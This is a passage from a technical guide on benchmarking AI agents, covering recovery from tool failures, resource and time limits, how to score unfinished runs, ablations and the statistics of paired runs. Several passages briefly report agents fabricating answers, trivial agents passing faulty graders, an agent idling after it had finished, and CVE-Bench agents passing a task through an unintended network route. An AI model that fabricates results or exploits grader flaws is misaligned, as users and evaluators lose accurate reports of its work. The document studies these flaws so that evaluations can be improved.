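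There is good evidence that models differ in this skill. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a blocked file. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. That difference could not have appeared in a test where every file opened normally.

Recovering from a failure is a different skill from the one the task was meant to test, and evaluators should score it separately. A flight-search benchmark that combines the two can give the same score to an agent that compares fares well and one that compares them badly but guesses airlines well. The harness may also have switched to a backup service without notifying the model, in which case the harness's designers deserve the credit for the recovery.

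A single score also doesn't show how an agent fails. In the tests with injected faults, Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as many answers. That difference matters a lot to a user who can't check the answers.

Counting how often an agent recovers is also not enough. In another of his experiments, Santos replaced one worker's output with a wrong but plausible record. Depending on the design, 88.5 to 100% of the runs still reached a result that passed the harness's checks, but only 31 to 56% gave the right answer. Santos reports the two rates separately, and a reader who saw only the first would think the agents had coped well.

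Separate scoring requires a rule for what counts as a different route. A repeated call that succeeds still tests the intended skill, so the pass can reasonably count towards a if the log also records the extra attempts. An answer from memory belongs in b. A pass that relied on a second search service could go in either group, depending on whether the benchmark is meant to test use of a particular API or the ability to find a fare by any means. The designers should decide this before they see the results.

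It also needs enough failures to measure. If 5% of 100 tasks time out, the estimate of b rests on five tasks. Testers can cause more timeouts, as WAREX does with website errors, or remove the tool to see how often agents pass without it. The sorting appears reliable if the categories are broad. Kaynar and colleagues found that two language models judging the same runs agreed 94% of the time on whether an agent was correct, fabricated an answer or failed honestly, but only 67% of the time on the exact pattern of behaviour.

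The combined score remains the right one for a company whose tools fail as often as in the test and whose fallbacks work equally well. A company with a more reliable network can't use a combined score of 0.59 to predict performance under its own conditions. If the evaluator reports a and b separately, the company can put its own timeout rate into the formula.

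## Time limits, computing resources and the scoring of unfinished runs

An agent may recover from a failed tool call, but it can't recover from reaching the run's time limit or exceeding its memory limit, because the harness or the computer then ends the run. Testers need these limits because computing costs money and some agents would otherwise run indefinitely. But the limits also determine which methods can succeed, and testers have to decide how to score the runs that are cut short.

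### Memory and the choice of method

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the sealed-off environments where the runs take place.

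The discrepancy came from how Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves for a container and another for the hard limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's system used it for both settings. If a program briefly needed a little more, the software ended the run. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

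Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. The table gives the results for three of them.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

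Increasing resources up to 3x prevented many crashes but added few passes, if any, because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that gain, leaving more than 2 points to other causes. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra resources let agents use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

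The task bn-fit-modify, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second method, even though both can solve the task.

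The uncapped score is about 6 points too high for a company that gives its agents only the recommended memory on similar tasks, and the 1x score is too low for a company with much larger machines.

The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, Anthropic found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models on Terminal-Bench, but Anthropic didn't test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

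Some of the 6-point gain may have come from repairing faulty tasks. Results on one task, compile-compcert, improved markedly with more memory. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and listed compile-compcert among eight tasks whose environment or resources could stop even a valid solution from running reliably. For such a task, a higher limit corrects a score that was too low.

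### How long a run may last

Time limits can affect scores even more. When Buchanan and colleagues tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version they released after their audit, more than half of the failed trials had run out of time. They then extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original.

At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own harness. The longer limit closed most of that gap and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Someone who saw only the standard scores might not have realised that these models mostly needed more time in Terminus-2. Small models such as Qwen3.5 9B also solved more tasks with extra time, but levelled off well below the strongest models.

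A short limit can also change which tasks seem hardest. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The group of tasks with the lowest score at 45 minutes improved the most, and the highest-scoring group changed. An agent has to run the other model on a draft task to find out how difficult it is, then adjust the draft, which takes time. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so the longer limit may not explain the whole increase.

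Models with equal scores can differ greatly in speed. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On the benchmark OSWorld, Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at "high", but took 4.4 times as long per task. A time limit between their usual running times could give Astra a large lead.

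That lead would be informative for a user who needs results quickly. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, uses time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first model and improving it step by step are different abilities.

Testers also have to decide what counts towards the limit. *CheckerBench* (2026) counts model response time and tool run time, but leaves out recorded queues for computing resources and maintenance pauses. *AlphaDiana* (2026) includes delays in serving the model and harness overhead. With the second method, an agent can fail because its provider is busy. Anthropic has noticed that its pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but hasn't formally measured the effect.

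A faster test environment doesn't always help an agent finish sooner. When Aggarwal and colleagues sped up the exchange of actions and screenshots, the environment's share of GPT-6 Astra's average task time fell from about 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but the total rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now often arrived before a program had updated its window, so the agent had to wait and look again.

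A tester can check how much a time limit affects the results without running the agents again. *AlphaDiana* rescored its recorded attempts at 17 lower time caps, counting a correct answer as a failure if it arrived after the cap. *CheckerBench* did the same at five caps from 10 to 50 minutes. This method can reveal a ranking that holds only at one limit. But it can't show how well an agent would do if it is told it has only ten minutes and picks a quicker method, or how many more tasks it would solve with a longer limit.

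### Three ways to score an unfinished run

Suppose an agent has repaired a program and is running one last check when its time expires. The evaluator can do one of three things:

- *Fail the run*, because the agent didn't finish in time.
- *Grade what it left*, in which case the repaired program passes.
- *Discard the run*, so that it counts neither as a pass nor as a failure.

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts a SWE-bench Verified run as unresolved if it exceeds two hours. *TML-Bench* also fails late runs, even if the agent has already saved a file of predictions. *CheckerBench* fails unfinished runs and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator, so an agent can't improve its pass rate by leaving difficult tasks unfinished.

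Buchanan and colleagues grade whatever work an agent has done when time runs out, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials they graded passed. If 30% of an agent's trials time out and 11.8% of those pass, counting every timeout as a failure instead would lower the agent's score by about 3.5 percentage points without any change in its work.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) also grade the work an agent has left when time runs out. Their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, consists of long professional tasks in fields such as finance and engineering, with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. Each run can last up to five hours. Only 3.8% of runs reached that cap, and they averaged 20.7 points, compared with 33.2 for the rest, which implies an overall average of about 32.7. Giving the capped runs zero would lower the average to 31.9, and discarding them would raise it to 33.2. These two results differ by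 only 1.3 points because so few runs reached the cap.

The 12.5-point gap between capped and other runs partly reflects task difficulty, so it doesn't measure how much the time limit lowered scores. The hardest group of tasks had the most capped runs, 6.4% compared with 3.1% in the easiest group. Within each of the three difficulty groups, the gap was smaller, between 5.7 and 9.4 points. Even within these groups, some capped agents were making no progress and might have scored no better with another five hours.

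Grading the files left when a run times out makes sense if users will receive those files at the deadline, whatever state they are in. But it can reward an agent that kept working after reaching a correct solution and might have broken it with more time. If users will wait for the agent to announce that it has finished, counting the run as a failure better predicts what they will get.

The second rule also favours agents that save usable drafts early. In Agents' Last Exam, capped runs in Codex averaged 35.1 points, close to the 36.8 for other Codex runs, while capped runs in Terminus scored zero. The two harnesses ran different models and partly different tasks, so this doesn't prove that Codex saves its work earlier. A tester could check when each one first wrote its output.

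### What discarding does to a score

Evaluators mostly discard runs whose problems they attribute to the infrastructure. To analyse how trials ended, Buchanan and colleagues kept only passes, completed but wrong answers, and agent timeouts. They left out the roughly 27% of trials that had other problems, such as interruptions at the model's provider, failed logins and crashed containers. This filter makes sense for studying agents' behaviour, but it could change a benchmark score considerably.

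Suppose an agent attempts 200 trials, the evaluator discards 54 of them (27%), and 80 of the remaining 146 pass. The published score is then

80 / 146 = 54.8%

The score on all 200 trials would depend on how the 54 discarded ones would have ended. It would be 40% (80/200) if all of them would have failed and 67% (134/200) if all would have passed. The published 54.8% is correct for the full set only if the discarded trials would have passed at the same rate as the others. If a third of them would have passed, the full score would be 49%, and the published one would be 5.8 points too high.

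The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of trials discarded, here 27 percentage points. Running ten times as many trials wouldn't narrow the gap if the evaluator still discarded 27% of them.

Discarding crashed runs can also distort a comparison. A second agent that attempts the same 200 trials, also passes 80, and never crashes would score 40%, almost 15 points below the first agent, although both passed the same number of trials. If the first agent crashed mainly on hard tasks, discarding those runs removes hard tasks from its score but leaves them in the second agent's.

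### When discarding is fair

An evaluator can fairly discard an unfinished run if the cause had nothing to do with the agent or the difficulty of the task, such as a provider outage before the agent's first action. The evaluator loses some data, but has no reason to expect that the missing run would have gone better or worse than the others.

Repeating an interrupted run is usually better than discarding it, as long as the evaluator fixes the rule in advance. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, allows up to three attempts with the same limits when a provider interrupts a run, and scores the first attempt that isn't interrupted. Choosing the best attempt instead would raise the score. If an agent times out, crashes or produces no code, the run counts as a failure. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise repeat runs after infrastructure failures, but score those in which the agent itself failed.

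Even random outages can bias a score, because they are more likely to interrupt a four-hour run than a ten-minute one. If long runs are mostly attempts at hard tasks, an evaluator who discards interrupted runs will discard too many attempts at hard tasks. Repeating the runs reduces this bias but doesn't remove it if the number of attempts is limited.

Discarding a failed run is unfair when the agent helped cause the failure. On bn-fit-modify, the log may show only that the container ran out of memory, which looks like an infrastructure failure, but the agent chose to install the packages. Anthropic's count of infrastructure errors includes containers killed for exceeding their memory. Discarding all the errors at the 1x setting, 5.8% of runs, would raise a score of 60% to 63.7%. According to Anthropic, most of those runs would have failed even with more memory, so most of that increase would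 be inflation.

Refusals and overlong answers are clearer cases. If a model declines a task or exceeds its maximum output, a customer with the same settings would probably see the same thing, so the run should count as a failure. Timeouts are more debatable. Sun and colleagues leave them out of their analysis of why agents fail, arguing that they reflect the environment rather than the agent's reasoning. But an agent that spends five hours on a hopeless plan has reasoned badly too. (Their benchmark scores aren't affected, because they still grade those runs.)

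When the cause of a failure is unclear, an evaluator can repeat a sample of the failed runs on a computer that is working properly. The infrastructure probably caused any failure that doesn't recur, but one that does recur may still not be the agent's fault. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier revision of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by the company Z.ai, which found that some containers lacked a program that Claude Code needed to run. Z.ai reported that fixing such problems raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Running the known correct solution and a second harness in the same container would help identify faults like these.

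### Setting limits that rarely matter

The task writers for Terminal-Bench 2.0 based the limits on the resources they had used themselves, and some of these limits were too tight. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits that had caused trouble to at least 1.5 times what the known correct solution and the grader needed. The new limits make these tasks feasible, but an agent that explores several approaches may need much more than someone who already knows the answer.

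Anthropic recommends that testers set a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher ceiling, chosen so that agents' scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a ceiling of three times the recommended resources, which prevented almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without clearly raising the score. A small real gain can still fall within chance variation, so testers would need many repeated runs to use this method well on a benchmark with few tasks.

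The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose settings for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they were likely to need, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The exception is Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes hit the time limit or its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

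Such generous limits suit users who can wait. But the team chose them based on the models available at the time, and a slower model could often reach the eight-hour limit. Buchanan and colleagues prefer to set a minimum on principle and test how scores change under different limits, rather than adjust the limits to particular agents. A benchmark can combine the two approaches if it also publishes how long each run took.

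Agents have to run again when the limits change, so Terminal-Bench now raises the first part of its version number whenever the tasks or resources change. When only the grader changes, the benchmark raises the second part, and evaluators can regrade the existing runs.

### Agents' control of their own running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can plan their work around a set amount of time, as a person can in an hour-long exam. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the original time limits, and told the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted every task with three different durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

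| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked until it finished the task, regardless of the requested duration. It ran over in 79% of runs with the shortest requested duration and stopped early in 89% of those with the longest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks, most of the difference between the models remained.

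These results matter for the rescoring method that *AlphaDiana* and *CheckerBench* use. If an agent like Fable takes about the same time however long it is told to work, a recorded run cut off at ten minutes is a fair estimate of how it would do with a ten-minute limit. An agent like Astra might plan its work differently under that limit, so the recorded run could underestimate how well it would do. This conclusion is tentative because the study used only one wording, and asking an agent to work for a full ten minutes isn't the same as setting a strict limit.

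An agent can keep to a time limit and still use the time poorly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

In *AgentTime*, agents asked to work for the longest time scored higher than those asked to work for the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks, and the same on nearly two-thirds. Buchanan and colleagues found large gains from longer limits, but a strict limit stops an agent, whereas agents in *AgentTime* could run past a short request and still receive a grade. Longer requests did help on some tasks, such as one from OSWorld on which Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour.

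The agents also predicted task times poorly. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times without any request were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's forecasts were too high on 83% of tasks. An agent that relies on such forecasts under a strict time limit may reject a thorough method that it had time to complete.

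## Detecting shortcuts by changing one condition at a time

To find out whether cached responses, frozen pages or perfectly reliable services helped an agent, a tester can rerun the agent on the same tasks with only one of those conditions changed. Several comparisons described so far are hard to interpret because more than one thing changed. The UniACE snapshots, for example, altered both which pages the agents could reach and how the text looked.

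### The procedure

1. Name the conditions that the score should predict, and the smallest difference in score that would matter.
2. Fix the model version, harness, prompts, tasks, grader and limits.
3. Change one condition, and check in the log that the change took effect.
4. Run every task under both conditions, each time from a clean starting state.
5. Compare the results task by task.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing down the smallest difference that would change a decision before paying for the runs. If the budget doesn't cover enough runs to detect that difference, the tester should narrow the claim or give no verdict.

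The second step is harder than it sounds, because agents react to details that nobody thinks of as part of the test. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes giving four models the same prompts on Windows and Linux. Several of them chose the programming framework .NET on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. In another test, of which cloud provider agents prefer, every file path contained the user name "azureuser". The agent picked Microsoft's own service, Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether the path had influenced it. Agents and their tools also update themselves, so a rerun two days later may use a different harness.

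It therefore helps to alternate between the two conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other. That way, if the model's provider is slow all afternoon, the delays affect both conditions about equally.

*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) applies the same design to a harness, changing one element in each phase and running each combination of configuration and prompt ten times.

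Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on two conditions together. With a full cache, calls never time out, so switching off the timeout fallback makes no difference. If the tester then restores the fallback and empties the cache, the score may still not drop, because the fallback now covers the failures. Only a run with the cache empty and the fallback off would show how much the agent depends on having one or the other. The tester should therefore also run the benchmark once with all the conditions set as they would be in real use. The gap between that score and the original estimates the total inflation, and the single changes help explain it.

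### Cache, delay and fallback

A server like StableToolBench's saves each new response, so the tester has to clear the cache before every task or stop the server from saving. If the tester cleared it only before the first task, responses saved during that task would be available in the second. The simulator will still hide outages if it stays on, but switching it off together with the cache changes two conditions at once.

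If the score falls when the cache is empty, the agent may have handled live services badly, or a service may have been down for the entire run, so that no agent could have used it. The answer key may also be out of date. For example, an agent that finds today's cheapest fare will fail if the key contains last month's. Having the grader look up the current answer fixes this. To measure the effect of outages, the tester can add a third run that uses live services but supplies a saved response whenever a call fails.

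An unchanged score is reassuring only if something went wrong during the live run. If every live call succeeded immediately, the run didn't test whether the agent could recover.

To test the effect of delay, the tester can delay every reply by, for example, ten seconds without changing its content. A proxy like WAREX's can do this for websites. A slower service can lower the score because the agent gives up too early or because the run reaches its time limit. Over forty calls, a ten-second delay adds almost seven minutes, so the tester should extend the time limit by that much for both the normal and delayed runs to rule out the second explanation. The added delay should also be too short to make the harness abandon a call, or the experiment will test timeouts instead. If the score rises under delay, the tester should first check for abandoned calls, since one may have triggered a fallback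 that does better than the intended route.

To measure the effect of a fallback, the tester can make the same call fail in the same tasks across two runs. The harness uses the fallback in one run and reports the failure to the model in the other. The difference in score is what the fallback adds when calls fail. The model can answer from memory in either run, so this test doesn't measure how much recall contributes to the score.

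### Removing the tools

An agent that still passes a task with its tools removed didn't need them for that task. *LiveBrowseComp* reports this test for six models on BrowseComp, whose questions are supposed to require long web searches. Without tools, the models answered between about 20% and 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools, 44.5%, and gained 28.5 points with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. Their scores with tools were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but search accounted for well under half of the first and about 70% of the second. Those scores would be a poor guide to choosing between the models for questions about last week's news, which neither could answer from memory.

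An agent can call a tool often without needing it. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash consulted the textbook supplied with the tasks in more than 93% of runs. Opus solved 204 of 341 tasks with the book and 200 without it, while Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. The totals differ little, but the book had larger effects on some individual tasks. Some runs benefited from the way it divided up a proof, while some runs without it found shorter arguments that suited Lean better.

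*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that work with images. Only a small share of problems could be solved by the agent with tools but not by either of two models without them. One of those two models was trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

Testers can also remove one tool at a time. The questions in *AgentHop* (2026) require following citations from one scientific paper to another. GPT-5.3 Codex answered 48.6% of them correctly without tools, 79.3% with every tool except keyword search, and 82.5% with all tools. Keyword search added only 3.2 points, but it might have added much more if the agent had not also been able to follow references.

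Removing a tool usually changes the prompt too, because the tool's description and instructions disappear. In *AlphaDiana*, removing tools lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons with one harness, ZeroClaw, and raised it in three of four with another, OpenCode. The increases suggest that some agents work better with a simpler prompt and fewer choices, but they don't show that the tools returned anything harmful.

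One way around this is to leave the tools in place but make them useless. LiveBrowseComp did this with BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection of pages, by deleting every page that supported an answer and leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. Average success over four attempts was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with the altered search. The agents must often have abandoned an answer that they could have given from memory. This result is useful for understanding how agents treat bad evidence, but 6.2% seriously underestimates how many questions they can answer without searching.

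An agent that answers correctly without tools didn't necessarily take a shortcut when it had them. It may have looked up the fact anyway and checked it properly. The test identifies the tasks on which a pass is poor evidence of search skill.

### An agent that does nothing

The cheapest test doesn't need a language model. The tester submits an empty response to every task and sees how many pass.

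Zhu, Jin and colleagues used such an agent to expose the τ-bench flaw described earlier, in which the grader accepts an empty response when the agent should refuse a request. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks. A second trivial agent, which printed all the data it could reach, scored 40% and 9.6% because some tasks only required the response to contain certain text.

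Both agents do the same thing every time, so their pass^k is the same for any k. A real agent's pass^k normally falls as k grows, so the do-nothing agent looks better by comparison at higher k, even though pass^k is meant to reward reliability.

An agent can earn the 38 points in its airline score legitimately, by reading the rules and refusing the requests. But the grader also passes an agent that never read the message. Checking that the agent explained the refusal to the customer would help distinguish the two.

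However, a score of zero for an agent that does nothing rules out very few shortcuts. An agent must call a tool to receive a cached fare, so one that makes no calls will never find that shortcut.

Some benchmarks subtract the trivial score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales results so that uninformative answers earn 0 and perfect ones earn 1:

rescaled score = (score − trivial score) / (perfect score − trivial score)

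With a trivial score of 38%, an agent that scores 69% would get 0.5. This makes the number easier to read but leaves the faulty tasks in place. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, ran a script that presses random keys, then tightened, replaced or dropped the checks that the script passed too easily. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit program that sends a benchmark's grader empty, fabricated and duplicated answers, along with correct ones.

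Publishing a trivial agent's score is one item on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote to help people build and assess benchmarks. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA met this item, because its paper includes results for a plain search engine. Seven of the ten had flaws in their tasks and seven in their marking, which the checklist also covers.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues also used the checklist to find an environmental shortcut in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills. One task is to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed it so consistently in trial runs that the researchers looked for a fault, and found that agents could contact the server directly because both were on the same container network. After the researchers blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%.

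Another checklist item is to freeze the environment when releasing a benchmark. This prevents faults like the one in OSWorld, where changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. But a cache or a snapshot would satisfy this item, so a benchmark can do well on the checklist and still contain the shortcuts that frozen data create.

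### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs an agent once on each of 200 tasks with a full cache, and once on each with an empty cache and live APIs. The results are:

| | Passes with empty cache | Fails with empty cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with full cache | 90 | 34 | 124 |
| Fails with full cache | 10 | 66 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The agent scores 62% with the full cache (124 of 200) and 50% with the empty one (100 of 200). The difference of 12 points comes entirely from the 44 tasks on which the two runs disagree:

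difference = (34 − 10) / 200 = 0.12

standard error = √(34 + 10 − (34 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.032

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 6 to 18 points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The 156 tasks with the same result in both runs don't favour either condition, so the test ignores them. If the cache made no difference, each of the other 44 tasks would be as likely to pass only with the full cache as only with the empty one, like the toss of a fair coin. About 22 would fall on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from even, using a formula that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also applies to paired runs:

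McNemar's statistic = (34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) ≈ 13.1

The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only one time in twenty. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur by chance about four times in 10,000, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

The formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable when few task results change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to exact coin-toss probabilities below 25 changed results. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method solves eight problems that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. The exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 3.9%, while the formula gives about 2.0%.

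The approximate and exact versions of the test can disagree even in large samples if the result is borderline. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a probability of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%, a difference too small to justify opposite conclusions.

Running the same tasks under both conditions makes the estimate more precise. If 62% and 50% had come from two separate sets of 200 tasks, the interval would run from about 2 to 22 points, because one set might have been easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to judging two students by the same exam instead of exams from different years. Across 40 pairs of models, Kotawala found that a paired comparison typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired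 one.

Kotawala's formula can also help plan how many tasks to run. If 22% of tasks change outcome between conditions, as here, 200 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 680 tasks.

The test doesn't show why the score fell. Suppose the log shows that a service was down throughout the live run for 20 of the 200 tasks, and that 14 of these had passed with the full cache. The tester can leave out all 20, including the six that failed both times, because leaving out only the 14 would bias the comparison. On the remaining 180 tasks, the agent passes 110 with the full cache and 100 with the empty one. The difference is now 5.6 points, and McNemar's statistic is only 3.3. Much of the drop came from outages that the agent couldn't have overcome, and there is only weak evidence that it handled working services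 badly.

A company that depends on those services should still use the full 12 points if outages are as common on an ordinary day as they were during the live run. One run can't show how common outages usually are, so the tester should repeat it on several days.

Outages also weaken the test's assumption that tasks succeed or fail independently. If 15 tasks use the same weather API, a single failure can change all 15 results, so the uncertainty is larger than the interval of 6 to 18 points suggests. Kotawala saw a similar effect in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. The benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other in the top ten. That number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. A tester can make a similar adjustment by grouping tasks that share an API.

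### Hits and misses within one run

Comparing the tasks that the cache covered with those it didn't requires only one run of the benchmark, but it can show a large difference even when the cache has no effect, because the cached tasks may also be easier.

Suppose half of the 200 tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent passes 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, with or without the cache. The cache covers 90 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones.

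success rate on cached tasks = (90 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4) / 110 ≈ 73%

success rate on the others = (10 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4) / 90 ≈ 44%

The gap is about 28 points, and all of it comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

The tester could remove the gap in this example by comparing easy tasks only with easy ones and hard tasks only with hard ones, but real tasks don't come with such clear labels. An agent that has misunderstood the task may also send requests that nobody has sent before, in which case the cache miss is a result of its mistake rather than the cause of its failure. A rerun avoids both problems by comparing each task with itself.

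### Two runs under the same condition

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much an agent's score changes between runs when the tester changes nothing. The study covers three models in two harnesses, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

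The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model and harness. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A researcher who ran it once before a change and once after could report an improvement of several points even if the change had no effect.

The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B shared their first 93 tokens, then one searched a particular file and the other searched a whole folder. The run that searched the file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other passed.

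This happened at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word. Small differences in how computers process requests still lead to different outputs, and scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. DeepSWE-Preview averaged 31.4% in one harness at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for a cleaner comparison may therefore be studying a much weaker agent than the one people use.

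The standard deviation of a score between runs was typically 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by less than about 4 points in 95% of cases. With 200 equally variable tasks instead of 500, that limit would rise to about 6.6 points, and a 5-point drop would fall within it. The 12-point drop in the worked example is well outside both limits.

The tester needs at least two runs under the same condition to see this variation for a particular benchmark. Suppose two full-cache runs give 124 and 121 passes, with 15 tasks passing only in the first and 12 only in the second. Then 27 tasks changed for reasons unrelated to the cache. Many of the 44 changes in the main comparison probably were too, so the tester can't conclude that the agent needed the cache for any particular one of the 34 tasks. The evidence that the cache had an effect is that many more tasks changed in one direction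 than in the other.

McNemar's test accounts for task results that change independently between runs, but not for a disturbance that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded provider. If the two full-cache runs differed by 10 points, something other than the cache would be influencing the scores, and a 12-point drop would be weak evidence of a cache effect.

More runs allow the tester to detect smaller effects. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed under each condition as

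n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per condition, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests three runs as a workable minimum, and *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) also uses three runs of each unchanged agent to estimate the noise.

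A tester who repeats runs should calculate each task's pass rate under each condition and compare those rates. Treating three runs of 200 tasks as 600 separate tasks would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Repeating runs reduces only the variation in the agent's behaviour, which Wang distinguishes from the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Only adding more problems can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

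### Changes in the ranking of models

To find out whether a condition favours some models over others, the tester has to run each model with and without it.

Suppose model A is the agent from the worked example and model B does the same 200 tasks:

| | Full cache | Empty cache | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Model B | 58% | 54% | 4 points |

A leads by 4 points with the full cache and trails by 4 with the empty one, so the cache seems to help A by 8 points more than it helps B. To check this, the tester subtracts B's change in score between the empty and full cache from A's on each task. If A passes a task only with the full cache and B passes it both times, A's change is 1 and B's is 0, so the task counts as 1. The average over all tasks is the 8-point difference, and the spread of the values gives its margin of error.

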